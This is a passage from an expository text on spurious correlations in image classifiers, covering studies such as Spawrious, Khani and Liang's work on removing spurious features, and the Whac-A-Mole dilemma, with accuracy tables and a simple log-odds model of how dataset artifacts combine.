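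In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) use the same definition but test only pictures that contain a dog. They generated pictures of four breeds, linked each breed to certain backgrounds in the training data, and changed the links in the test data. A standard ResNet18 was between 47% and 73% accurate on the six versions of the test. The test measures how often the background leads the classifier to the wrong breed, not whether a background alone triggers a breed prediction. This may be the more useful measure for an auditor, because most errors in practice will involve an object that is present.

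### Context as evidence

People also use context to recognize objects. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* against treating every link between an object and its background as spurious. For example, some fungi grow only in certain surroundings, so the background helps to identify them.

The researchers compared classifying the whole picture with classifying a crop around the object. They also tested a combination that weights each answer by how clearly a detector has found an object, then chooses the more confident one. The table shows accuracy in percent. SigLIP2 is a vision-language model, and ConvNeXt is a standard image network. For fungi and dog breeds, the researchers trained a separate ConvNeXt on crops.

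| Model and test | Whole picture | Crop | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| ConvNeXt, fungi | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| ConvNeXt, unusual photographs (ImageNet-A) | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 |
| ConvNeXt, objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 |
| ConvNeXt, Spawrious dogs | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |

Removing the background lowered scores by a few points when the test pictures resembled the training pictures, and raised them by much more when they didn't. The first two rows may exaggerate the value of context, because some crops missed the object. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge this problem for fungi, which are hard to locate.

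The large gains in the last three rows support the opposing view, that any reliance on an artifact is a hazard because conditions can change. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia classifier, trained on X-rays from three American hospitals, that had learned to detect a metal token technicians place on the patient. Each hospital places the token in a slightly different position, so its position can help predict pneumonia as long as the hospitals have different rates of the disease. But it gives no reliable information about a patient at a fourth hospital.

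Alavi analyses a simple model in which both views can be right. Each clue points to the correct label a fraction u of the time, independently of the others. The best classifier for the training data gives each clue a weight of log(u / (1 − u)) and adds up the weights for each label.

Suppose the lesion's appearance indicates the correct diagnosis 90% of the time and the ruler does so 95% of the time. Their log-odds weights are 2.20 and 2.94, so the classifier follows the ruler whenever the two disagree and is 95% accurate. At a clinic where the ruler indicates the wrong diagnosis 95% of the time, the classifier's accuracy falls to 5%. A classifier that used only the lesion's appearance would be 90% accurate in both settings.

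If the ruler is right only 80% of the time, its weight is 1.39. It still changes the score, but it can't outweigh the lesion, so it never changes the classification. If an ink marking is also right 80% of the time, the two artifacts together weigh 2.77, which is enough to outweigh the lesion. An artifact that is harmless alone can therefore be harmful alongside others. In this model, misleading artifacts can't overturn a correct reading of the lesion as long as the lesion weighs more than all of them combined.

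Real networks don't necessarily add up evidence this neatly, but in one experiment they came close. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted artifacts. Summing the artifacts' separate effects on each picture predicted accuracy on combinations of misleading artifacts almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

### What it costs to act on a flag

Developers usually try to remove a flagged feature, which has drawbacks even when the flag is correct. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, trained networks to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. One version also received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings.

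| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earring label | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the label lowered overall performance by one point, but performance rose by 26 points for one group and fell by 11 for another. Whether the removal was worthwhile depends on which errors matter most.

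Khani and Liang show that accuracy can fall even when the removed feature adds no information beyond the others. With few training examples, many rules fit the data, and training favours the one with the smallest weights. Suppose the correct rule is y = 2a + 2b, but b is zero in the only training example, where a = 1. Without the spurious feature, training gives b a weight of 0. If the spurious feature is s = a + 2b, training divides the weight between a and s and learns y = a + s, which equals 2a + 2b. The spurious feature leads to the correct rule only by luck, since s = a − 2b would have made the rule worse.

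These losses would probably be smaller with a large medical dataset. The networks trained on only 1,000 labelled images, and in a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the gap shrank as the training set grew. The experiment also doesn't show what erasing the earrings would do, because they remained visible in the photographs.

Removing one artifact can also expose another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, created pictures of city and country cars, each with a background and a second object, such as a fireplug or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. The researchers then trained classifiers with GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the worst results, using labels for one artifact or both. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when an artifact didn't match the car.

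| Artifacts labelled in training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Correcting for one artifact more than doubled the loss from the other. Li and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the other artifact, but Alavi offers another explanation. Suppose the car contributes 2.2 towards the correct label, a matching background adds 1 and a mismatched object subtracts 2.5. The total is 0.7, so the classifier is right. If the correction removes the background's contribution, the total falls to −0.3 and the classifier is wrong, although the object's weight hasn't changed. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor would have to insert the object into the same pictures before and after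 the correction and compare the changes in score.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a watermark to the test photographs raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. When the model was trained to rely less on texture, the increase was 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so the six-point difference is three photographs, which is weak evidence that the texture training increased reliance on the watermark.

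The most damaging mistake is to treat a genuine feature as an artifact. A test of reliance can't prevent this, because a good classifier should react strongly to changes in what it is meant to classify. Alavi tested this in an experiment on birds by replacing the bird with one of the other class but keeping the original label. The reliance test flagged this edit along with the real shortcuts. A check of 50 edited pictures showed that all had the wrong label, so the system rejected the edit. Without that check, the system trained the classifier on the mislabelled birds, and worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.
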